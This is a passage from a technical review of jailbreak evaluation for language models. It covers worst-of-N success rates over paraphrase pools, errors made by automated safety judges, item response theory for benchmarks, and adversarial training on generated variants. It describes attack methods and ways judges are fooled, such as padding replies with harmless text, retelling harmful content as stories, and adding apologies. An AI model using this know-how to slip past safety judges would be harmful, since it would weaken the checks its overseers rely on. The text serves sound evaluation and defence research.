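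| Missing wordings | Those least like the training examples, even if they state the request plainly | Mostly answered |
| One stock output | Those that fail to set off the stock reply, with mostly full answers as a result | Refused in the same stock words when they do set it off |
| General instability | Hard to predict from the wording, and different for each model | Change from answer to refusal about as often as harmful ones change the other way |

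Existing results only partly separate these predictions. In Heverin's results, full compliance was about three times as common as partial compliance for GPT-4o and twice as common for GPT-4.1. This pattern fits a stock reply that either appears or doesn't, but it is also consistent with the other explanations.

Lüdke and colleagues found that reply-conditioned pools beat ordinary paraphrases. Learned cues or missing wordings could explain this result, because a generator that never sees the seed is less likely to repeat its details or phrasing. But loss of intent could also explain it.

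The requests that stay refused are a more demanding test. If some are so far above the threshold that wording can't matter, no faithful paraphrase of them should succeed. Lüdke and colleagues report scores of 88% to 100%, so few requests could fit this description. Either the hardened 8-billion-parameter models have almost no such requests, or many of the successful paraphrases asked for something milder. The share of faithful paraphrases that succeed for each seed would help to decide between these explanations, but a worst-of-N score doesn't show it.

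Testing whether a model's decisions are unstable in general, and not only on harmful requests, requires a matched set of harmless requests. A tester could reword JailbreakBench's paired harmful and harmless requests with the same generator and compare how often the model changes its decision on each set.

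## How the number of variants changes the score

A worst-of-N score depends heavily on how many variants the tester tried. Suppose that a variant drawn at random has a chance *a* of getting a harmful reply. It fails with probability 1 − *a*. If the draws are independent, all *N* variants fail with probability $(1-a)^N$, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

$$W(N)=1-(1-a)^N$$

Suppose the book-club assistant gives away the murderer in response to one rewording in 1,000, so that *a* is 0.001. The chance that the same assistant leaks at least once is 0.1% with one variant, 9.5% with 100 and 86.5% with 2,000.

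A pool with no successes doesn't prove that *a* is zero. If all 2,000 variants of a seed fail, the 95% upper limit for *a* is about 0.15%. At that rate, a pool of 20,000 would contain about 30 successes.

### When some seeds are weaker than others

Each seed has its own value of *a*, and the score for a list is the average of *W*(*N*) over its seeds. Lists with the same average *a* can therefore have very different scores. In the table, the average *a* is 0.5% in every row.

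| How weakness is spread over the seeds | 1 variant | 100 variants | 2,000 variants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every seed has a chance of 0.5% | 0.5% | 39.4% | 99.996% |
| Half have 1%, half have 0 | 0.5% | 31.7% | 50.0% |
| Most are close to 0, a few are much higher | 0.5% | 29.4% | 78.3% |

The last two rows swap order between 100 and 2,000 variants, so a ranking of models at one pool size may not hold at another.

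The last row uses a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use this family to predict the results of large tests from small ones. If *u* and *v* are the two numbers that set the curve's shape, averaging $(1-a)^N$ over the distribution gives

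$$W(N)=1-\frac{\Gamma(u+v)\,\Gamma(v+N)}{\Gamma(v)\,\Gamma(u+v+N)}$$

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. The table's last row has *u* = 0.5 and *v* = 99.5. For large *N*, the share of unbroken seeds shrinks in proportion to $N^{-u}$, so with *u* = 0.5 it takes four times as many variants to halve it.

*How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) reports this same slow decline in real data from repeated attacks on 159 HarmBench prompts. For any single prompt, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially, as the formula predicts. The average failure rate across prompts falls much more slowly because a few prompts have a tiny chance of success and need very many attempts. Llama 3 8B was an exception because every prompt succeeded within the attempt budget, so no such group remained.

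Feng and colleagues used 100 attempts per seed to predict the score at 1,000 attempts and were off by 1.66 percentage points on average, compared with 12.04 for a simpler method. They also found a reversal like the one in the table. With one attempt against GPT-4.1 mini, random character changes did worse than a method called ADV-LLM, but they had overtaken it by 15 attempts.

Their Beta distribution has no group of seeds with exactly zero chance of breaking, so it predicts that every seed will eventually break. If a model refuses some requests in any wording, this prediction will be too pessimistic for much larger pools, and a tenfold extrapolation may not reveal the error.

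When Addepalli and colleagues sent 1,000 paraphrases of each request to GPT-4o, about 2.2% of the paraphrases succeeded, and 67% of the requests had at least one success. If every paraphrase had had the same 2.2% chance, practically all of the requests would have had one, so the successes must have been concentrated in some of the requests.

Lüdke and colleagues reported a score of 53% for GPT-5 using 100 variants per seed. That score could mean that each variant of every seed had a 0.75% chance of succeeding, in which case nearly all seeds would break with 2,000 variants each. It could also mean that GPT-5 is very weak on 53% of the seeds and never fails on the rest, in which case adding variants would not change the score.

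### Near-duplicate variants

The formula assumes independent draws. Suppose instead that a paraphraser writes ten rewordings of "Who is the murderer?" and then makes 200 copies of each that differ only in punctuation. If the assistant treats all copies of a rewording alike, the 2,000 replies provide no more information than ten would.

Statisticians describe such overlap by the correlation *r* between the outcomes of two variants. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 if they always match. If one outcome has variance *V*, the average of *N* outcomes has variance

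$$\frac{V}{N}\,\big(1+(N-1)r\big)$$

An average of *n* independent outcomes has variance *V*/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the number of independent variants that would estimate the average rate equally well:

$$n=\frac{N}{1+(N-1)r}$$

With 2,000 variants and a correlation (*r*) of 0.1, the effective number of independent variants (*n*) is about 10. Adding more variants of the same kind barely increases *n*, because it can never exceed 1/*r*.

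Putting this *n* into the worst-of-N formula would be a mistake, because a worst-of-N score depends on the chance that all the variants fail at once, while the precision of an average depends only on how pairs of variants vary together. The pool of ten rewordings has an average correlation of about 0.1, and so does a pool with 632 copies of one rewording and 1,368 unrelated ones. Both therefore count as about ten variants for estimating the average rate. But if each distinct rewording has a 0.5% chance of success, the pool of ten rewordings breaks the seed 4.9% of the time and the other pool 99.9%.

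The worst-of-N formula can hold even when the variants look alike. If a tester draws each variant separately from the same generator, the draws are independent, even if the generator keeps producing much the same sentence. The lack of variety affects *a* instead. If a generator had only one wording for each seed, *a* would be near 1 on some seeds and near 0 on the others, and extra draws would add very little. Variants are correlated when they aren't drawn separately, for example when a tester edits earlier variants or asks a chatbot for a list of rewordings in a single reply.

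### The lower bound for models trained to refuse

Lüdke and colleagues derive a minimum for *a* by assuming that the generator's requests and the target's replies are both close to one shared distribution of text. If that minimum is 3% per variant, 100 variants should break the seed at least 95% of the time.

The assumption about the target is hard to defend for a model trained to refuse. Suppose a plainly worded harmful request gets a fully harmful reply 90% of the time in ordinary text, but only 1% of the time from the target. The gap is then at least 0.89. The bound covers only requests whose average harmfulness in ordinary text exceeds the success threshold by at least the gap. With a threshold of 0.5, a request would need an average score of 1.39, but the maximum is 1. At that threshold, any gap above 0.5 excludes every request, so the bound guarantees nothing.

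Lüdke and colleagues answer that the two distributions need to be close only on the requests that matter. Using the safety-trained target as the shared distribution removes the target's gap but increases the generator's. Suppose 90% of the requests that lead to the chosen reply under the target's own distribution count as successes, but only 3% of the generator's requests do. The generator's gap is then at least 87 percentage points, so the bound is at most 3%, which is the generator's success rate.

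They also argue that the rise of the attack success rate with *N* directly estimates *a*, and that their results on hardened models therefore show that successful prompts remain after safety training. The conclusion about hardened models is reasonable, since a harmful reply is evidence of a successful prompt regardless of the theory's assumptions. But the estimate of *a* works only for a single seed. A curve for 100 seeds averages 100 different values of *W*(*N*), so it doesn't determine a single value of *a*.

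### Choosing a summary

The best statistic to report depends on what the tester wants to know.

| Question | Suitable summary | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| How often does a typical variant succeed? | Average rate over variants, calculated for each seed and then averaged | Hides differences between seeds |
| How many requests could someone break with a given number of tries? | Worst-of-N score, plotted for every *N* up to the size of the pool | Says little about typical use |
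| Does the model treat equivalent requests alike? | Share of seeds with mixed outcomes, meaning both safe and unsafe replies | Tends to grow with the pool |
| How much effort does a break take? | Median number of attempts, or cost, to the first success | Has no value if most seeds never break |

The average rate suits a developer who expects ordinary users to phrase requests in many ways, provided that the variants resemble what those users write. It is a poor guide to what a persistent attacker can do. The worst-of-N curve is better for that purpose, and a tester can draw it from an existing pool without collecting more replies. If *c* of a seed's *n* variants succeeded, the chance that a random selection of *N* of them includes a success is

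$$1-\binom{n-c}{N}\Big/\binom{n}{N}$$

With two successes among 2,000 variants, a random selection of 100 includes at least one of them 9.8% of the time.

Whether a seed has mixed outcomes is relevant to consistency, but it depends on the pool size almost as much as the worst-of-N score does. A seed with *a* = 0.001 has an 86.5% chance of mixed outcomes over 2,000 variants, but two variants picked at random would have different outcomes only 0.2% of the time, since the chance of a mismatch is 2*a*(1 − *a*). This mismatch rate doesn't depend on the pool size, so it seems a better measure of consistency.

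Effort can be measured by the expected number of attempts to the first success, which is 1/*a*, or 1,000 when *a* is 0.001. Half of such searches succeed within 693 attempts. Averaging this number over seeds is difficult because a seed that never breaks has no first success, and leaving it out makes the model look weaker than it is. Cost can also change the ranking of two methods. Beyer and colleagues note that using many cheap prompts with low success rates may save an attacker money, but a provider could notice and block a stream of very similar requests.

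Reporting several summaries together can reveal patterns that any one of them would hide. Maple, Kumar and Tapwal (2026), in *Single-Configuration Attack Success Rate Is Not Enough*, tested 36 settings of an attack that sends requests in a code. On Llama 3.1 8B, the best setting succeeded on 17% of 100 HarmBench prompts and the average setting on 2.7%, but 43% of the prompts broke under at least one setting. They propose reporting this last figure along with

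$$\frac{\text{best rate}-\text{average rate}}{\text{best rate}}$$

which was 0.84 here. A value near 0 means that the best setting is typical, and a value near 1 means that it is exceptional. The measure depends on which settings the tester includes, since adding a few useless ones lowers the average and raises the result. A paraphrase test has the same problem if the tester can choose among generators.

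### Comparing results across studies

Studies often compare scores based on different numbers of attempts. Chouldechova and colleagues examine a paper that reported a success rate of 89% for its own method on a Llama 2 model and 31% for GCG, which adds odd tokens to a request. The paper's method had 392 replies per prompt to choose from, while GCG had one. With 392 tries, a prompt with a 1% chance of success per try succeeds at least once 98% of the time.

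A similar experiment with 100 prompts varied how randomly the target chose its words. The average success rate of a single reply stayed at about 20% except at the most random settings, but the share of prompts that succeeded at least once in 49 replies rose with randomness. Many prompts became less likely to succeed, while others went from practically no chance to a small one. These changes roughly cancelled out in the single-reply average, but over 49 replies even a small chance could produce a success.

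Any test of paraphrases should therefore include a control that sends the original wording as many times as there are paraphrases. Chouldechova and colleagues got a success rate of 83% on Llama 2 7B by sending each unaltered prompt 50 times with high randomness. In an earlier study, the best of 17 jailbreak methods reached 88% with about as many tries, although that study used a different judge. Both figures are probably inflated because the prompt list contained many acceptable questions.

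Beyer and colleagues found that technical details can also change the success rate. They ran GCG against Llama 3.1 8B with several reasonable choices of chat formatting, token filter and numerical precision, and the rate ranged from 71% to 85%. Leaving out the system message lowered it to 47%. On Llama 2, mishandling a single whitespace token reduced the rate from 91% to 63%.

Each of these experiments used only 100 prompts, so chance could explain some of the smaller differences, such as the one between 77% and 85%, but not the differences of 28 points or more.

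Many studies use even fewer prompts. Beyer and colleagues list evaluations with 40, 50, 100 and 159, and the researchers often don't explain clearly how they chose them. They also re-examined OpenAI's claim that its o1 model was better than existing models at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones. By their estimate from a published chart, o1 refused 274 of 313 harmful requests and Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 247, a statistically significant difference. But o1 handled 232 of 250 harmless requests correctly and Claude handled 222, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance. OpenAI's larger internal tests supported the claim, but outsiders couldn't have confirmed it with the public lists of prompts.

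The number of seeds limits how well the score generalises to new behaviours, however many variants each seed has. The 10,000 prompts sent to GPT-5 covered 100 behaviours, so the 95% confidence interval for the score of 53% runs from about 43% to 63% when the score is applied to new behaviours of the same kind. More variants would measure these 100 behaviours more precisely but provide no information about others. Small lists can still be useful, as Beyer and colleagues acknowledge, because even 50 prompts can show a large enough effect.

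They recommend that researchers compare attacks either at the same budget or at the same success rate. They also recommend keeping tests with one attempt separate from tests with many, partly because every extra reply gives the judge another chance to make a mistake. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) similarly notes that choices outside the attacks could still influence the results of earlier benchmarks.

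### Separating the model from the prompt

A success rate of 20% could mean that the model is robust or that the prompts were easy to refuse. Exam designers have the same difficulty with test scores, and they use item response theory to estimate the ability of the test-takers and the difficulty of the questions together. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, applied it to 192 language models and eight safety benchmarks. They model the chance that model *m* responds safely to prompt *j* as

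$$P_{mj}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d_j(\theta_m-b_j)}}$$

Here $\theta_m$ is the model's robustness and $b_j$ is the prompt's difficulty, on the same scale. When they are equal, the chance is 50%. The discrimination $d_j$ sets how sharply the chance rises as robustness increases.

If two prompts both have a discrimination of 1.5 but have difficulties of 0 and 3, a model with a robustness of 2 responds safely to the easier prompt 95% of the time and to the harder one 18% of the time. A model with a robustness of 0 responds safely 50% and 1% of the time, respectively. Because the calculation includes each prompt's difficulty, researchers can compare models that answered different sets of prompts, which they can't do with raw percentages.

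Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that discrimination, meaning how sharply a prompt separates safer models from less safe ones, varied roughly tenfold within every benchmark. Ten prompts chosen to suit each model estimated its full HarmBench score better than ten random prompts did. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies the same kind of adaptive testing to six benchmarks, and *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (2026) uses related methods to audit data from HELM Safety.

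The amount of information that one prompt gives about a model is

$$I=d_j^2\,P_{mj}\,(1-P_{mj})$$

which is greatest when the chance of a safe reply is 50%. This helps to explain why very large pools can be poor at comparing models. If one treats a seed and all its variants as a single test item, every additional variant makes the item harder to pass. With 2,000 variants, all three of the ordinary open models that Lüdke and colleagues tested scored 100%, so the test could not rank them. A pool size at which about half of the seeds break would separate them better.

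A single scale doesn't fit the data very well, however. One underlying ability explained 47% of the variation between models across the eight benchmarks, while three explained 77%. HarmBench and a benchmark of stylistic rewordings fell into the same group, which Fonseca Rivera and colleagues call refusal strictness. This suggests that resistance to rewording overlaps considerably with a general tendency to refuse. Models that did well on this group also tended to refuse harmless requests more often.

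AdvBench fell into a different group, along with a set of health questions. The judges may partly explain this, because only these two benchmarks used string matching. Either way, the grouping is a reason for caution about studies that mix AdvBench and HarmBench seeds in one score.

Each model answered each prompt only once, so the estimated difficulty of a prompt combines what it asks for with how it is worded. A study with many variants could split it into a part for the seed and a part for the wording:

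$$P_{mjv}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-d_j(\theta_m-b_j-w_v)}}$$

where $w_v$ is the extra difficulty of variant *v*. A high score could then come from a weak model, a difficult seed or an effective wording, and the estimates would show which.

Even this version assumes that, apart from differences in overall robustness, a wording is equally difficult for every model. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) gives some reason to doubt this. Only 151 of 3,212 prompts (4.7%) succeeded at least 90% of the time on all twelve models tested. Differences in robustness could explain part of this, but a single difficulty for each prompt can't easily explain why prompts that worked reliably on one model carried over more often to models built on the same base than to others. In the data of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues, 41 pairs of models were too similar in ability for a 40-item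 test to distinguish, yet a typical pair disagreed on 1,052 of the roughly 5,000 prompts. Two models with the same score may therefore have quite different weaknesses, and a pool of variants that finds many of one model's weaknesses may miss those of the other.

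## How judge errors add up over a large pool

A worst-of-N score counts a seed as broken after a single harmful label, so a few mistakes by the judge can decide the result. Suppose the book-club assistant never names the murderer, but the judge wrongly labels one harmless reply in 1,000 as a leak. If these errors are independent, the assistant would appear to break on 86.5% of seeds after 2,000 replies per seed, the same score as an assistant that really leaks once in 1,000 replies.

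With 2,000 replies per seed, keeping the share of seeds wrongly counted as broken below 5% would require a judge that makes no more than about one false alarm in 39,000 harmless replies. The usual validation sets are far too small to confirm this. A judge that made no false alarms on 300 harmless replies could still have a false alarm rate of 1%. Confirming a rate of one in 39,000 would take about 117,000 labelled harmless replies with no false alarms.

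The assumption that the judge's errors are independent matters greatly. If the same average error rate came entirely from 1% of the seeds, where the judge misread one harmless reply in ten, only 1% of the seeds would be wrongly counted as broken.

### False alarms and misses on the same replies

Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as Attack Success?*, ran eight judges on identical replies. One of the researchers also labelled 1,040 of the replies by hand, all from GCG attacks on Llama 2 and Llama 3, and found 48 harmful ones, a success rate of 4.6%. The table shows four of the judges, with the success rate for each being the share of replies it flagged.

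| Judge | Harmless replies flagged (of 992) | Harmful replies missed (of 48) | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search for refusal phrases | 27 | 7 | 6.5% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 20 | 3 | 6.3% |
| HarmBench's judge | 6 | 21 | 3.2% |
| OpenAI Moderation | 45 | 35 | 5.6% |

OpenAI Moderation caught only 13 of the 48 harmful replies, but it came fairly close to the human rate because its false alarms offset its misses. The two kinds of error don't cancel in a worst-of-N score. A judge that misses one harmful reply may still catch a later one, but no later reply can undo a false alarm. HarmBench's judge raised the fewest false alarms of the four, on 0.6% of the harmless replies. If its errors were independent, it would still wrongly mark about 45% of seeds as broken after 100 harmless replies.

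Some of the errors clearly weren't independent. Of the 34 harmless Llama 3 replies that OpenAI Moderation flagged, 32 appear to be refusals, mostly of requests about bombs or other weapons. The tool checks the reply without the request and flags refusals that mention bombs. In the book-club example, this would be like counting "I can't tell you whether the gardener killed the colonel" as a leak. This kind of error affects few seeds, but with a large pool, those seeds would almost always be counted as broken.

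Which model appeared weaker also depended on the judge. With HarmBench's judge, the success rate was 4.4% for Llama 2 and 1.9% for Llama 3. With OpenAI Moderation, it was 3.5% for Llama 2 and 7.7% for Llama 3. The human labels showed little difference between the two models.

### The March 2026 audit

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) is the largest check of judges on the replies that attacks produce. The auditors took 100 requests from HarmBench and attacked four open models, Gemma 3 1B, Gemma 27B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 3 32B. They used five attacks:

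- sending the unaltered request repeatedly
- GCG
- a version of GCG that learns from a judge's scores
- PAIR, in which a second language model keeps refining the prompt
- random character changes, with up to 10,000 attempts per request

The auditors scored the replies with the fine-tuned version of Souly and colleagues' judge, which Lüdke and colleagues also used. People then labelled only the replies that scored above 0.5. The auditors labelled 2,370 themselves and outside annotators labelled another 4,272, for a total of 6,642 (the paper also gives 6,442, evidently a slip). The auditors reviewed 90 of the outside annotators' assignments and agreed with 95% of the labels.

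The labels ran from 1 for an explicit refusal to 5 for full compliance, and anything from 3 up counted as harmful. This standard is fairly lenient toward the attacks, because it includes partial compliance with heavy caveats and instructions that would fail in practice.

Even so, only 1,437 of the flagged replies were harmful and 5,205 were harmless. The paper prints the percentages for these two groups the wrong way round, as 78% and 22%. It also reports that the number of replies falls from score 1 to score 5, which fits the counts. The judge's precision, the share of its positives that are correct, was therefore about 22% on this sample. That figure depends on the mix of attacks and models, so it can't be applied to other studies.

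Precision can be this low even when a judge rarely makes mistakes. Suppose a model complies once in 10,000 attempts, and the judge catches every harmful reply but also flags one harmless reply in 1,000. About ten of every eleven flagged replies would then be false alarms.

The auditors next tested four other judges: Aegis-Guard, HarmBench's judge, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3. They used 2,746 of the labelled replies, half harmful and half harmless for each pairing of model and attack, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The paper gives the average accuracy as 57% in one place and 53% in another, both close to guessing.

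Judge accuracy depended on the combination of attack and model. On replies to unaltered requests, the accuracy of HarmBench's judge ranged from 45% for Llama 3.1 8B to 58% for Gemma 27B. Replies from the smaller models were slightly harder to judge on average.

Changing JailJudge's cut-off wouldn't have helped much. For Llama 3.1 8B, the auditors found that it scored a random harmful reply above a random harmless one from 48% of the time, for the version of GCG that learns from a judge, to 64%, for ordinary GCG.

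The title's comparison with a coin flip needs some care, because one judge had already flagged every reply in the test as harmful. Judges therefore got no credit for correctly dismissing thousands of plain refusals. On a more ordinary set of 100 replies, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, measured an accuracy of 83% for HarmBench's judge and 92% for Llama Guard 3. The coin-flip audit shows that these judges are poor at rechecking flagged replies, which is still a serious problem for a worst-of-N score because it depends entirely on such replies.

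The auditors corrected the reported results by multiplying each attack's success rate by the judge's precision for that attack. In one comparison, random character changes had the highest success rate before the correction and the lowest after it. This attack makes so many attempts that false alarms accumulate. The auditors also found that human ratings of the replies' harmfulness did not consistently rise as the attacks progressed.

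Nobody in the audit labelled the replies that the first judge had passed as safe, so the audit doesn't measure how much harm that judge missed, and the corrected success rates may be too low. None of the five attacks used a diffusion model, so the audit also doesn't give a precision for reply-conditioned pools, and multiplying Lüdke and colleagues' scores by 22% would be wrong.

The closest human check comes from Limbach, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026), in *All you need to break LLMs are Black-Box, Adapting, Efficient, Transferable, Harmful*. They trained LLaDA to write prompts whose replies score highly with Souly and colleagues' judge. Even with the judge's cut-off raised from the usual 0.5 to 0.8, automated judges overstated success by 213% in the worst case, making the reported rate about three times the one in the human evaluation. The trained generator still did considerably better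 than the strongest alternative when people judged the replies. So false alarms don't account for all of the success of diffusion-generated prompts, but they can make it look much larger than it is.

### The hardened models under a second judge

Lüdke and colleagues also report results with a second judge, which are the best available check on their main scores. The table gives worst-of-2,000 scores on JailbreakBench for the three hardened versions of Llama 3.

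| Target | Diffusion variants, Souly and colleagues' judge | Diffusion variants, HarmBench's judge | Random character changes, Souly and colleagues' judge | Random character changes, HarmBench's judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAT | 98% | 82% | 6% | 3% |
| Circuit Breakers | 100% | 91% | 77% | 85% |
| MixAT | 88% | 45% | 2% | 1% |

On MixAT, the two judges disagree about at least 43 of the 100 behaviours. If MixAT had never complied, independent false alarms on about one reply in 940 would have been enough to produce the 88% score.

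However, the same error rate would also have given random character changes a score of about 88%, but they scored 2%. The judge evidently makes very few mistakes on MixAT's replies to random changes, presumably because most of those replies are refusals. If false alarms explain the 88%, they must come from a kind of reply that MixAT gives more often to the diffusion variants. These could be full answers to milder requests, since some of the variants drifted in meaning and such answers are harder than refusals to tell from harmful replies.

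The lower score may also be wrong. In Wan and colleagues' test, HarmBench's judge missed 16 of the 26 harmful replies from Llama 3, and 14 of those were answers to requests for misinformation such as fake news. If it regularly misses that kind of content, some of MixAT's seeds could count as safe despite many harmful replies. The drop from 88% to 45% shows the MixAT score depends heavily on the judge. People would have to read the flagged replies to tell which figure is closer to the truth.

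The results for LAT and Circuit Breakers hold up better under the second judge. But that judge isn't always stricter, because it raised the score for random changes on Circuit Breakers from 77% to 85%. The diffusion variants' lead on that model shrinks from 23 percentage points to 6, and with 100 behaviours a 6-point lead could be due to chance. On LAT and MixAT, the lead is large under both judges.

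Lüdke and colleagues also averaged their success rates over all possible cut-offs for the first judge, and got 78% on LAT, 75% on Circuit Breakers and 66% on MixAT. The success rates fall steeply at stricter cut-offs. A success rate can't rise as the cut-off gets stricter, so MixAT's must have been at least 88% at every cut-off below 0.5. Its average above 0.5 can therefore be at most 44%. The same calculation gives at most 58% for LAT and 50% for Circuit Breakers. Lüdke and colleagues conclude that their findings don't depend on the cut-off. This is true of the ranking, because the diffusion variants had the highest average on all six open models, but the success rates themselves do depend on it.

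Disagreements this large are not unusual. *MultiBreak* (2026), a benchmark of jailbreaks that run over several messages, reports that two recent judges differed by about 30% in the success rates they gave the same two models.

### Harm that judges miss

Misses push the score the other way. *ATTCK-R* (2026) gives a formula that combines both kinds of error. If *a* is the true rate of harmful replies, *m* is the share of them that the judge misses, and *f* is the share of harmless replies that it flags, the share of replies that it flags in total is

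$$q=(1-m)\,a+f\,(1-a)$$

Suppose the judge never raises a false alarm but misses half of the harmful replies at random. For a seed with a true rate of one harmful reply in 1,000, the chance of catching at least one in 2,000 replies falls from 86.5% to 63%. For a seed with a true rate of one in 100, it stays above 99.9%. Random misses therefore hide mainly the rarest failures. A judge that always misses a certain topic or style is worse, because sampling more replies of that kind doesn't make it any more likely to catch one.

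Eiras and colleagues found that style alone can cause judges to miss harmful replies. They took 50 harmful and 50 harmless replies and had a language model rewrite them as bullet points, as news or as a story. New human labels for the rewritten replies matched the original labels at least 99% of the time. HarmBench's judge missed 6 of the 50 harmful replies in their original form and 18 when they were retold as stories. ShieldGemma's misses rose from 25 to 35, and WildGuard's from 1 to 6. Llama Guard 3 missed one fewer, but its false alarms rose from 6 to 9. Bullet points made all four judges slightly more accurate.

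They also added long harmless passages before and after each reply. WildGuard, the most accurate of the four judges on the original replies, then missed all 50 harmful ones. This was a deliberate attack on the judge, and ordinary variants wouldn't usually produce such replies.

An apology can also mislead a judge. In *Safer or Luckier?*, Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025) gave 11 models two copies of the same answer, one with an apology added at the start, and asked which was safer. The correct verdict was a tie, but GPT-4 Turbo chose the apologetic copy almost every time. Adding an apology had much less effect when the judges compared answers from two different models, changing the win rate by at most 15 percentage points. One judge, Command R, rated apologetic answers as less safe. These judges compared answers, but a judge that labels single replies could make the same mistake when a model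 apologises and then complies.

For some judges, false positives are a bigger problem than misses. The human audit in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* found that WildGuard labelled many refusals as compliance but few compliant replies as refusals.

A judge's sensitivity to style is a particular concern in paraphrase tests because the wording of a request can affect the style of the reply. If one variant asks the book-club assistant for the murderer's name and another asks for a bedtime story about the crime, both replies may reveal that the gardener did it, but the judge may catch only the first. The tester might then wrongly conclude that the assistant is safer when asked for stories.

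### Remedies and their costs

The most reliable remedy is to have people read each seed's flagged replies until they find a real success. If 22% of the flags are correct, as in the audit, that takes about five replies on average. But if all of a seed's flags are false, someone has to read every flagged reply. Finding harmful replies that the judge passed as safe takes far more reading. If one in 1,000 of those passed replies were harmful, a random sample of 3,000 would contain about three.

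The auditors recommend collecting several positives per seed instead of stopping at the first. With a precision of 22% and independent errors, the chance that at least one positive is real rises from 22% with one positive to about 70% with five and 91% with ten. These chances would be lower if the judge repeated the same mistake on a seed. A tester could also require a minimum number of positives before counting a seed as broken. Requiring five would reduce the share of seeds wrongly counted as broken in the opening example from 86.5% to about 5%. But it would equally reduce the chance of detecting a seed with a real success rate of one in 1,000, since the number of positives doesn't show whether they are real.

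Correcting for precision takes less work, because a tester needs human labels for only a sample of the positives. Multiplying the success rate by the precision, as the auditors did, is right only if each flagged seed has one positive. Suppose a judge with 22% precision flags 80 of 100 seeds. If each of the 80 has one positive, about 17 are really broken. If each has five, the estimate rises to about 56, and a tester who reports only the simple product would make the model look much safer than it is.

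Neither version corrects for misses. Rearranging *ATTCK-R*'s formula corrects for both kinds of error,

$$a=\frac{q-f}{1-f-m}$$

but it applies to the average rate over replies, and it requires good estimates of *f* and *m* for the same attack and target. If the judge flags 8% of replies, with *f* at 5% and *m* at 10%, the true rate is about 3.5%. If *f* is really 7%, the true rate is only 1.2%. With the very low rates typical of a large pool, a small error in *f* can make the result meaningless, or even negative.

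Testers can also choose seeds that are easier to judge. The auditors selected the 41 behaviours on which the judges were most often right, and average accuracy rose to 70%. That is still low, and it may be slightly inflated, because they appear to have used the same labels to choose the behaviours and to measure the improvement. Leaving out the hard cases also narrows the test. The list may exclude subtle propaganda, for instance, and then a good score wouldn't show how the model handles such requests.

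Adding more judges helps less than one might hope. The auditors found behaviours on which the judges agreed almost unanimously and were still wrong. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant had more success with carefully chosen panels, which agreed better with people and were less, though still somewhat, sensitive to style. *When Scanners Lie* (2026) proposes checking the judge with a separate model, which raised accuracy from 72% to 89% in tests with a widely used security scanner. That improvement is useful for average rates, but an 11% error rate is far too high for a worst-of-2,000 score.

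A judge can also score how useful a reply is, so that a compliant tone alone doesn't count as success. *RASET* (2026) compares several judges with human labels on 150 replies. Judges that gave little weight to quality counted garbled or useless text as a success. Requiring a quality score of at least 4 out of 5 agreed best with the human labels, while requiring a 5 removed all the false alarms but missed more harmful replies. Wan and colleagues saw a similar effect with one judge that scored replies from 1 to 5. The success rate fell from 4.6% when scores of 3 and above counted to 1.3% when only 5s did.

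Usefulness is also harder to judge than tone, even for people. Wan and colleagues note that an annotator who can program can tell whether code would work, but may accept an invented claim about an unfamiliar country's history.

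## Training models on the generated variants

Developers can also use a pool of variants for adversarial training, in which they search for inputs that make the model fail and train it to handle them. Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues do this with reply-conditioned variants in *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, and call the method Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT).

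### The gap that the method addresses

Let $\ell(x,y)$ be a loss that is high when a disturbed version of the request *x* would make the model give the harmful reply *y*. Developers can average this loss over a training set of *n* pairs, but what they care about is the average over everything people might write:

$$R_{\text{emp}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(x_i,y_i)\qquad\qquad R_{\text{pop}}=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim q}\big[\ell(x,y)\big]$$

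Here *q* is the distribution of natural requests and replies, restricted to harmful replies. If the book-club assistant trains only on direct questions in English, $R_{\text{emp}}$ can be very low while $R_{\text{pop}}$ stays high because of questions in the past tense or in Welsh. Hu and colleagues argue that earlier methods searched for worse disturbances of the same few requests and so did not address requests missing from the set.

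### How the training works

For each of the 100 behaviours in HarmBench's training split, LLaDA wrote 1,000 requests to fit a harmful reply. Hu and colleagues sent these to the model they wanted to train, scored its answers with Souly and colleagues' judge, and kept the 16 highest-scoring requests per behaviour, or 1,600 in total.

Training then alternates between two steps. An inner search changes the embeddings of a request to make the loss as high as possible. Embeddings can take values that match no real word, so the result usually isn't a text that anyone could type. Methods of this kind often allow only small changes, but Hu and colleagues set practically no limit on size and restricted only the number of search steps. The outer step adjusts the model's weights to bring the loss down again. The full objective is

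$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim D,\;x\sim p_{\text{diff}}(x\mid y)}\Big[\max_{\delta}\big(\log p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)-\log p_\theta(r\mid x+\delta)\big)\Big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{b}\Big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid b)\,\|\,p_\theta(\cdot\mid b)\big)\Big]$$

*D* is the set of harmful replies, $p_{\text{diff}}$ is the diffusion model, $\delta$ is the change to the embeddings and *r* is a refusal. Suppose that, under the worst change found, the book-club assistant names the gardener with probability 0.2 and refuses with probability 0.1. The first term is then log 0.2 − log 0.1, or about 0.69. If training moves these probabilities to 0.01 and 0.8, the term falls to about −4.4.

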